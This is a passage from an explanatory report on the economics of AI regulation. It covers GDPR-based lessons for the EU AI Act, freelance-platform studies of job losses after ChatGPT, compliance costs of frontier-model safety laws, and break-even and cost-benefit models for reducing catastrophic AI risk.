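Researchers can estimate the loss from prevented launches indirectly, as Janßen and colleagues did. They estimated how many launches the GDPR prevented, what share would have succeeded based on earlier launches, and how easily users could switch to something else. Each step adds uncertainty, but leaving the loss out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

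### How far the lesson applies to AI rules

Under the GDPR, duties depend on risk, and Bassini and colleagues describe this approach as a blueprint for the EU's AI Act. Both laws also apply to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so researchers will struggle to find AI products that the Act does not affect, just as they struggled to find apps unaffected by the GDPR. The cost of working out what the Act requires is probably also a greater burden for small firms, as it was under the GDPR.

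The GDPR's €18.1 billion, however, is a poor guide to what the AI Act will cost. Almost every business holds personal data, if only about its own staff, whereas the Act's detailed requirements apply to a minority of AI systems. The support study for the AI Act also avoided the largest omission in the 2012 GDPR estimate by including staff, software and testing, but it left out the products that companies might abandon.

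The size of that loss should vary by type of AI. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model is like the Play Store developers. It can launch cheaply but can't easily predict success, so a rule that deters many attempts will probably deter some good ones. The maker of a hospital scanner that uses AI spends years developing it and usually knows who will buy it, so compliance costs are more likely to stop products with weak prospects. So few companies develop the largest models that one company's decision to stay out of the EU could matter more than the average effect on all the others.

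Timing will complicate measurements of the AI Act's effects. Venture investors reacted much less when the GDPR was adopted in 2016 than when it took effect in 2018, while app launches began to fall before it took effect. A study that uses the months just before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply as its baseline could miss products that developers had already dropped.

The planned EU database of high-risk systems will list only products that companies bring to market, so it will not show which ones they abandon. Researchers could start now to count launches of comparable AI products inside and outside the high-risk categories, and ask developers each year which projects they have dropped and why. The German survey did not ask app developers such questions until October 2019, 17 months after the GDPR took effect, so it missed those who had already left the market.

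## What freelance markets showed after ChatGPT

Researchers could only estimate how many apps the GDPR prevented, but freelance platforms record the jobs that clients post. On websites such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, clients hire people around the world for tasks like writing a blog post or building a web page. Three separate studies found that over the eight to ten months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, postings for work that AI can do were 20–24% lower relative to other postings.

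The studies measured the effects of a technology's arrival, so their figures may not predict how a restriction on AI would affect workers or what a retraining programme would achieve. A rule that limits the use of AI may not simply reverse the effects of its arrival.

### Why researchers study these platforms

Freelance jobs are small. According to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), employers posted 1.1 million jobs on Freelancer.com in the 2024 fiscal year, and the average completed job paid about $335. A client who gets a usable product description from ChatGPT doesn't have to post the job, whereas a company would have to dismiss an employee or leave a position empty. "There is little friction in this marketplace," the researcher Xiang Hui says in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* adds that an ordinary job combines many tasks, such as meetings, emails and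 managing people, so AI can take over some without replacing the worker.

Platforms also record the date of each posting, the skills required, the client's budget and the number of bids, so researchers can follow demand week by week. However, postings don't always lead to paid work. Freelancer.com's payments of just over $130 million in that year imply about 390,000 completed jobs, roughly a third of the number posted. If many of the postings that disappeared would never have led to a hire, freelancers lost less work than the fall in postings suggests.

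### The first estimates

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork. Three other studies counted postings on unnamed platforms: *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025). All four used difference-in-differences.

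| Study | Period | Affected work | Comparison group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | January 2022 – April 2023 | Writing and editing | Less affected occupations | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2021 – July 2023 | Writing, software, engineering | Data entry, video and audio services | Postings −21% |
| Liu and colleagues | September 2021 – August 2023 | Skills with high exposure scores | Skills with low exposure scores | Postings −20% |
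| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021 – September 2023 | 12 groups of skills that AI can replace | 45 groups it barely helps with | Postings −24% |

Liu and colleagues report their result as −22.1%, but that is a change in logarithms, which corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 20%.

The 2% fall in jobs on Upwork looks tiny by comparison, but it isn't an ordinary percentage either. Most freelancers there have no new job in most months, so Hui and colleagues used a scale that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros. With so many zeros, a change of −0.02 on that scale does not mean 2% fewer jobs. Their more detailed results are easier to interpret. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, while about 18% of freelancers in the sample started one in an average month. Those who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these figures imply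 a fall of about 11%:

(1 − 1.2 ÷ 18) × (1 − 0.047) = 0.89

The true loss may be larger, because the researchers collected the profiles in April 2023 and missed anyone who had already closed an account.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform has the following numbers of postings a week (the figures are invented).

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 720 | −28% |
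| Video editing | 500 | 450 | −10% |

If writing had followed the same trend as video editing, it would also have fallen by 10%, to 900 postings. The actual number is 720, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is 720 ÷ 900 − 1, or −20%. Researchers usually compare relative changes like this because the categories differ in size. Subtracting the raw changes would attribute a loss of 230 postings to ChatGPT, but this method wrongly assumes that writing would otherwise have lost only 50 postings, the same number as a category half its size.

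The result depends heavily on the comparison group. In the 2024 working paper by Demirci and colleagues, average postings fell by about 39% for writing and 12% for the comparison group, which gives their estimate of a 30% relative decline for writing alone. But within that group, data entry fell by about 21%, while video and audio services fell by only 7%. Writing postings therefore fell by 22% relative to data entry and by 34% relative to video and audio. If clients were also using AI for data entry, the 34% figure is closer to the truth.

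On the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, postings for unaffected work, the comparison group, rose by 17%. That growth accounts for more than half of the 24% gap between unaffected and replaceable work. Postings for replaceable work fell by about 11% from their earlier level (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89), and a writer looking for work would notice this fall rather than the 24% gap. The paper reports a fall of 7%, a figure that comes from wrongly adding the percentage changes instead of compounding them.

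### What happens when writers become video editors

Difference-in-differences assumes that ChatGPT does not affect the comparison group. This assumption fails if displaced writers start competing for video jobs. Suppose the platform in the example has 1,000 writers and 500 video editors, and every posting leads to a job. Before ChatGPT, each freelancer has one job a week. The next table shows what a researcher who measures jobs per freelancer would find afterwards.

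| Writers who switch to video | Jobs per writer | Jobs per video editor | Estimated effect on writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 | −20% |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.82 | −7% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +7% |

The platform has 720 writing jobs in every row. If a tenth of the writers switch to video editing, ChatGPT appears to have helped writers, because fewer people share the writing jobs and more people share the video editing jobs.

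Counting postings avoids this problem, since a posting does not depend on how many people want the job. But a smaller bias remains in the opposite direction. If the newcomers push down the price of video editing and clients respond by posting 5% more video jobs, the comparison group falls by 5.5% instead of 10%. The estimated loss for writing then rises from 20% to 24%.

Yiu, Seamans and Raj examined millions of records from a large freelance platform, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They found that after ChatGPT's release freelancers bid on fewer jobs and changed which kinds they applied for, and some left the platform, according to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Liu and colleagues found that many freelancers moved into programming, which ChatGPT had made easier to enter. That study's affected group included programming, so these moves probably did little harm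 to the comparison.

Some freelancers may also have moved into unaffected work. In the data from Teutloff and colleagues, postings in the unaffected groups rose by 17% and applicants per posting rose by about 6%, so total applications there grew by roughly a quarter. Displaced writers may account for some of this growth, but AI tools that make applications quicker to write may also have contributed.

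### Did the early losses last?

The losses grew during the first nine months. Liu and colleagues estimate that postings in the affected markets fell by about 10% immediately and then by another 5% a month. This estimate has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline on the platform. They suggest that the market might recover as freelancers learn new skills and clients work out which tasks still need a person.

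Newer evidence shows no clear recovery, but it doesn't show how much of the continuing decline AI has caused. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They found that demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). This is much less than the early estimates, but the study counts completed contracts rather than postings, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that the losses faded.

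The raw counts of job postings look worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, cites figures from Vollna, a firm that tracks Upwork postings. In 2025, 11 of the 12 main categories shrank. Writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27% and translation by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market fell by 19.1%. When almost every category falls, something other than AI may be responsible, such as a weak economy or clients moving to another platform. Relative to the whole market, entry-level postings fell by about 13%.

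Some work also shifted to other skills. Teutloff and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, postings for building AI chatbots nearly tripled and those for machine learning rose by 24%, relative to unaffected work. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Total income from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which presents November 2026 research with Upwork, finds larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work for freelancers, but a shift towards larger projects fits the independent evidence that short jobs suffered most.

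*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs clients post on Upwork. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of replacement, in which work more common on ChatGPT than on Upwork lost market share and work less common on ChatGPT gained it. Because market shares add up to 100%, a gain in share does not prove that clients posted more jobs of that kind. The baseline is the first half of 2023, after many of the early losses had already happened.

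The studies found different effects on web development. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026) found that freelance web developers gained work and earnings after ChatGPT's launch, while translators lost both. Demirci and colleagues found 21% fewer postings for software, app and web development. Both results could be right if the developers who stayed active won a larger share of a smaller market. *AI and Jobs* (2023), an earlier version of the first study, could not check this because the platform limited how many web development and translation records the researchers could retrieve.

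### Skill gave little protection, except to those who switched

Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with high past earnings, good success rates or a "Top Rated" badge lost at least as much as others, although they had expected that good freelancers might be safer. AI may narrow the gap in quality between good and average writers, which makes a high price harder to justify. Similarly, Siddiq and Zhang found that in the most exposed categories, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who gets hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful.

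Skilled freelancers were better at changing fields. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the work freelancers bid on was programming. Among freelancers with perfect ratings who had worked in affected markets, this share rose by 7 percentage points relative to similar freelancers in less affected markets. Among those with lower ratings or none, it rose by 1.4 points. Freelancers who had earned nothing before ChatGPT moved slightly away from programming.

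### From a new technology to a rule

Suppose a government wants to protect writers by restricting AI writing tools. An analyst might start with the 30% fall in writing postings, which leaves 70 of every 100 that existed before ChatGPT. If the restriction makes a tenth of the clients who use AI stop, and the number of lost postings is proportional to the number of clients using AI, then 3 of the 30 lost postings return, for a total of 73.

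The true number is probably lower. Some of these clients will write the text themselves or do without it. Others had never hired a freelancer and started producing text only because AI made it cheap.

Some evidence suggests that adoption matters. Demirci and colleagues measured interest using Google searches that combine "ChatGPT" with a type of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Postings were about 8% lower when this measure was one standard deviation higher. But people often search for things they never use, and the comparison covers only six types of work. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) comes closer to what an analyst needs, because it tracks what individual firms spent on freelance marketplaces and AI providers between 2021 and 2025. It finds that firms are replacing labour with AI, but unevenly, so the effect of a restriction would depend on which firms it reached. Italy's ban does not settle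 whether the effects reverse when people lose access to AI, because the two teams that studied software developers there reached conflicting results.

### Are employees like freelancers?

Teutloff and colleagues found larger losses for short freelance jobs than for long ones. This suggests that the results don't apply to employees, because if they did, losses should be about the same for both.

| Expected length of the job | Change in postings for replaceable work, relative to unaffected work |
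|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3–9 weeks | −13% |
| 9–18 weeks | −11% |
| 18–52 weeks | −6% |

Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that the harm to permanent jobs would be even smaller, at least in the short run. Hui and colleagues also warn against applying the size of their estimates to ordinary employment.

Data on employees show no sign of the fall in earnings that freelancers experienced. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that average weekly earnings in the more exposed half of US occupations rose by $105 between December 2022 and August 2025, compared with about $60 in the other half. Exposed occupations paid more to begin with, so the gap is smaller in percentage terms. Payroll data do show less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, so some of the same pressure may reach employees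 more slowly.

The freelancers also live in different places from the workers a government usually has in mind. In the main Upwork sample, 16% were in the United States, and on the platform that Liu and colleagues studied, 92% came from developing economies. A US restriction on AI writing tools could therefore raise costs for American clients while sending much of the recovered work to writers in other countries.

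### What clients do with the money they save

The third assumption is that clients don't buy more of other kinds of freelance work. If a company saves $200 on product descriptions and spends it on a video, the writer loses $200 but freelancers as a whole lose nothing. Comparing writing with video would then exaggerate the writer's loss, because spending on video rises as spending on writing falls.

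The growth in chatbot and machine learning work shows that clients do find new things to buy, but it is harder to say whether this makes up for the losses. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in demand, relative to unaffected work, across all 59 groups of skills that AI helps with but cannot replace. Postings for novices in those groups fell by about 15%. Many of the people who lost writing jobs also lacked the skills to take the new chatbot work.

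Much of the extra spending will also happen outside the freelance platform, where these studies have no data. Hui and colleagues cite research on eBay, where machine translation helped small businesses sell more abroad, though it may have reduced translators' earnings. A government that restricted machine translation could see the translation jobs it had protected in the freelance platform's records, but it would need trade data to see the lost exports.

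### Would retraining pay?

The study by Liu and colleagues seems to directly estimate the value of retraining. Freelancers who kept relying on affected markets without moving towards programming lost 20.8% of their monthly income from the platform. At average earnings of $5,916 a year, that is about $1,230 a year each. Those who did move towards programming had no significant loss.

Estimates of a training course's benefit should not count the whole $1,230, because the people who switched on their own mostly had better records and might have coped well anyway. If a course lets one trainee in five avoid the loss, its average benefit is about $250 a year per trainee, which would pay for a short online course but not for a degree.

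Even that could be too high for the market as a whole. Demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work, while the number of bids per programming job rose by roughly 22%. A trainee who wins a programming job may only be taking it from another freelancer. Society then gains much less than the trainee does, and less still if the government trains thousands of people for the same kind of work. The subsidy would do more good if it helped people into fields where demand is growing, but based on the platforms' records, many of those jobs appear to require experience. Huxiu reports that clients ask for an expert on nearly half of the AI-related IT and networking projects on Upwork.

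### What the data can be used for

Freelance platforms are most useful as an early warning because clients change what they buy within weeks, while a company may take years to change how many people it employs. In the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, Johanna Einsiedler, who worked on the study with Teutloff, says the full impact has probably not appeared yet, because AI affects freelancers sooner. A labour ministry could track postings by skill and look more closely at any skill that falls behind comparable ones for several months. It should use more than one platform. An alarm based on raw counts on Upwork would have gone off in 11 of 12 categories in 2025, too many to help anyone decide where to send money.

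The same data show how easily AI replaces a particular skill, which an exposure score can only predict. Teutloff and colleagues found that, relative to unaffected work, postings fell by 59% for writing "About us" pages but by 20% for blog posts. Postings for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, while those for less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew held up better. Postings for fiction and explainer-video scripts did not fall significantly. Estimates for a single skill are noisy, and some of these skills may have been growing or shrinking before ChatGPT, so the ranking of skills is more reliable than the exact numbers. The ministry could use that ranking to correct an exposure score that puts all writers or all translators in one group.

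Freelance platforms could also provide evidence about the effects of rules. Postings usually record the client's country, so a researcher could compare how many writing jobs Italian and French clients posted during the four weeks when Italy had no official access to ChatGPT. If Italian clients went back to hiring writers, the increase in their postings would be a much better guide to the effect of a restriction than the fall in postings after ChatGPT's launch.

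## Valuing safety rules meant to prevent rare disasters

A disaster that a safety rule prevents leaves no record, which makes it hard to assess rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The direct cost of these rules is fairly easy to estimate, and for the largest models it appears to be well under 1% of what developers invest. The benefit depends on how far a rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. The economist Charles Jones calculated that it could be worth spending 15.8% of GDP a year to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, but that result seems to depend on a mismatch of units.

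### What the rules would cost developers

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to make developers of general-purpose models reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, document their models and set up a quality management system. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that these duties, the strictest then under negotiation, would cost 0.07–1.34% of the investment in a model.

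The method resembles the standard cost model. For the smallest models in the analysis, five employees on San Francisco salaries spend three months on extra testing, which costs €362,500. Outside evaluators charge $3,000 a day, and the evaluations cost €101,162 in total, including the developer's staff time and an allowance for failed ones. Documentation and quality management add €360,000. Most of that amount comes from the EU's 2021 figures, which had little evidence behind them.

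The next table shows the totals by the number of calculations used to train a model, a rough indicator of its capability.

| Calculations in training | Investment (€ million) | Compliance cost (€ million) | Compliance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 61 | 0.8 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | 234 | 1.0 | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 457 | 1.0 | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | 1,993 | 1.4 | 0.07% |

The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. If only a tenth of the hardware cost were attributed to GPT-4, compliance would cost about 1.2% of the investment instead of 0.22%. The analysis also assumes that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Compliance would cost about 3.4% of the investment for a small company that trained a 10²⁴ model with a staff budget of €5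 million.

These changes still leave the direct cost small. The cost of delay is a larger omission. If a three-month evaluation delays the release of a model that would earn €400 million a year in profit, the developer could lose €100 million, about 70 times the highest compliance cost in the table.

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, wrote the analysis to influence the negotiations and used it to recommend stricter rules. It chose several assumptions that raise the estimated cost, such as the salaries. But a low compliance cost does not show that stricter rules would reduce risk.

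In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and on very large computing clusters. It estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies were large enough to be affected and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. The department did not put a monetary value on the hours or the benefits.

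Industry groups called the 5,000 hours far too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were a company's compliance officer. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but ChatGPT's estimate is below the government's figure and Grok's is close to it.

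*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) uses a similar method to estimate that the paperwork for New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, would take 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year and 280–1,600 in each later year. These estimates are weak evidence because they came from chatbots, which have no records of how long this work takes. Rinehart also opposes the law and used the June 2025 bill, which New York later amended. Still, even 2,810 hours would cost only $562,000 at a hypothetical $200 an hour. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original law covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, so the paperwork would have cost them less than 0.6% of that spending.

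California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, two other state laws on frontier models, seem to have no comparable published estimate. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a task that NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* describes as relatively modest. The audit should therefore cost less than a technical evaluation of the model itself, which The Future Society priced at €101,000–410,000.

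### How much a rule has to reduce the risk

A break-even analysis avoids having to predict what a rule will achieve. For a rule against a single kind of disaster, the formula is:

required yearly fall in probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from the disaster

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in losses. Dividing the yearly cost by the loss shows that the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

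The $1 trillion could stand for 100,000 deaths, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This value reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Whether a rule can lower the risk by the required 0.01 points depends on how large the risk is without the rule.

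| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.005% | Cannot break even |

The size of the disaster matters as much. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The amended RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. To be justified by preventing a $1 billion loss, the hypothetical rule would have to lower the yearly probability of that loss by ten percentage points. The rule is therefore much easier to justify as protection against the worst disasters than against those that barely meet the legal definition.

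The cost must also include opportunity cost. If the same rule kept $900 million worth of useful products off the market each year, the required fall in the probability of the $1 trillion disaster would rise to 0.1 percentage points.

### Jones's estimate for extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, an average American would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

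In the model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone either dies or lives on. More spending means less consumption now but a better chance of enjoying the future, and society chooses the amount that maximises

satisfaction from consumption now + probability of survival × value of future life

The baseline assumes an extinction risk of 1% without any spending. Half of this risk is impossible to remove, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest:

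remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

Here *n* is total spending measured in years of GDP. The calculation values a life at about 180 years of average consumption at the start, and somewhat less by the end of the period, when people have fewer years left. It gives no weight to future generations. With these inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

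The next table shows how the result changes when one input changes.

| Changed input | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Twenty years until the risk is over | 10.2 |
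| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high even if all of Jones's inputs are right, because of a problem with the units. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person at the $56,000 of yearly consumption that Jones uses. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

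The likely reason is that the March 2025 version of the paper measures the value of life in years of income but the cost of spending in units of ten years of income, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper than it is. If both are measured in years of income, the best amount of spending is zero at the baseline and stays zero until the initial risk reaches about 2.4%. With an initial risk of 5%, it would be about 8% of GDP a year.

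The correction does not show that society should spend nothing. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that $100 billion is easy to justify. If the United States spent that much every year for ten years, it would break even if this lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, counting only the lives of its 340 million people. Under Jones's formula, the spending would lower the risk by only 0.01 points. But that formula is an assumption, and the first safety projects could be several times as effective as it implies.

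In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, though he acknowledged that the exact number is unknown. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without the great weight that longtermism gives to future generations.

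### Are the probabilities anything more than guesses?

Jones's 1% is a judgement. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites had a higher median answer, either 5% or 10% depending on the question. But nobody can check these answers against a record of past extinctions, and experts on AI are not necessarily good at forecasting.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from AI misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, at 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic, cost-effective safety efforts by companies and governments. Taken literally, an eight-percentage-point fall in the probability of a $1 trillion loss is worth $80 billion. But the fall is the combined effect of many measures, so a government could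 not credit it to a single rule.

Leaving the risk out because it is uncertain means assuming it is zero, which is also a guess. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 0.2%. The average risk is 0.02%, so the hypothetical $100 million rule breaks even if it halves the risk. The official can therefore be fairly sure that the danger is negligible and still have a reason to adopt the rule. However, the calculation is only as reliable as the 10% and 0.2% estimates, and an official who wanted a different answer could easily choose other numbers.

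### Does the rule reduce the risk at all?

Even a well-founded estimate of the danger would not show how much a particular rule reduces it. Rinehart argues that the real obstacle to building weapons is obtaining dangerous materials, not access to AI models, and that people can misuse even a carefully trained model. If so, testing models would prevent few disasters.

The baseline matters here too. Rinehart reports that Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, wrote that most AI companies would not have to change much because the act mainly stops companies from cutting corners. If so, the act's costs and benefits would come mainly from the few companies that would otherwise cut corners.

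A safety rule could even increase the risk of disaster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which researchers learn nothing about safety. The pause prolongs the danger from the existing model, but computing power keeps growing, so the developer then spends less time in the later, more dangerous stages. In the paper's example, the pause lowers total risk if it begins before month 12.8 and raises it if it begins later. Faster development after the pause could also add to the danger if risk rises steeply with speed.

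Officials can treat a rule's effectiveness as a range that includes zero and negative values. If a rule costing $100 million a year has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly risk of a disaster by 0.03 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.01 points, the expected reduction is 0.014 points, enough for the rule to break even if the disaster would cause a $1 trillion loss. Ignoring the possible harm would raise the estimated reduction to 0.018 points. Small trials, incident reports and tests of whether safeguards work could improve such estimates.

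### What if slower progress costs lives?

AI may speed up medical research and raise incomes, so a rule that delays it can also harm people. Suppose new AI-designed treatments would save 30,000 lives a year. A one-month delay would then result in 2,500 more deaths, a loss of $25 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. To justify that delay, the rule would have to lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 2.5 percentage points.

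In earlier work summarised in the August 2025 slides, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. If a given percentage increase in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If it is worth less to them as they get richer, the limit falls to 2% or below. But if AI also halves death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they would gain years of life as well as more goods.

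These results weaken the case for stopping AI, but they are less relevant to requiring tests or spending more on safety, since such measures need not delay the benefits by much. Jones's 2025 calculation assumes that society will develop AI anyway.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where the computing power for extra safety research should come from. In the paper's starting case, an AI company uses 50% of its computing power to improve its models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Taking the extra power from customers does not delay better models, while taking it from model improvement delays them but gives safety researchers more time before each new model arrives.

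In the main example, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. If the extra safety work is concentrated early in that period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan describes these figures as a scenario built from risk judgements, so they do not measure what safety research achieves. They do show that risk can sometimes be reduced without slowing progress.

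### Ranking policies without pricing every harm

Analysts can also compare policies by several criteria without converting everything into money. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* on three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. None is a rare disaster, but analysts could in principle use the same method to compare safety rules, or to include benefits such as the fairer decisions that California did not value in money.

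The researchers started with short stories about each harm and actions that members of the public had proposed in response, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. They scored each combination of actions as follows:

score = *a* × reduction in harm − *b* × cost + *c* × public support

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express how much each criterion matters. The researchers estimated the reduction in harm by having a language model rewrite each story as if the actions were in force, then rate how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. They had adjusted the model's instructions so that its ratings resembled those of human readers. The researchers rated the costs themselves, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and marked some actions as unworkable. Members of the public rated how strongly they agreed with each action and how urgent it was.

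The 31 actions against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. This search method starts with random combinations, then repeatedly mixes the best ones and makes small random changes. It finds good combinations but not necessarily the best one.

| Weights | Average number of actions chosen | Fall in severity (points on a five-point scale) |
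|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| Only harm counts | 11 | 1.76 |
| Half on harm, a quarter each on cost and support | 5 | 1.58 |
| Half on cost, a quarter each on harm and support | 2 | 1.42 |
| Half on support, a quarter each on harm and cost | 2 | 1.19 |

Five actions achieved about 90% of the reduction that 11 did, and the longer lists often included unworkable actions. A government could use such a result to drop expensive actions that add little.

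The list is short under equal weights partly because Barnett and colleagues add up the costs of the chosen actions but average their public support. Each extra action therefore raises the total cost, while even a popular one may not raise the average support.

The estimates of harm are also uncertain. They measure how harmful a story seems rather than what a policy would do, and the language model may write a happier ending because its instructions mention a policy. In one of the datasets used to adjust the model, human readers hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability score of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The four researchers provided the cost ratings, and the sample for the public ratings was not representative. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a starting point for discussion and want policymakers to review its results.

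For rules on frontier models, stories and public ratings would be an even weaker guide to effectiveness, because few people can judge whether an audit makes a biological attack less likely. A ministry could ask specialists in biology and computer security to rate effectiveness, and ask the public which harms matter most and what costs are acceptable. The resulting ranking could narrow a long list of proposals to a few. The ministry would still need a break-even analysis for each remaining proposal, because a ranking cannot show whether even the best one is worth its cost.
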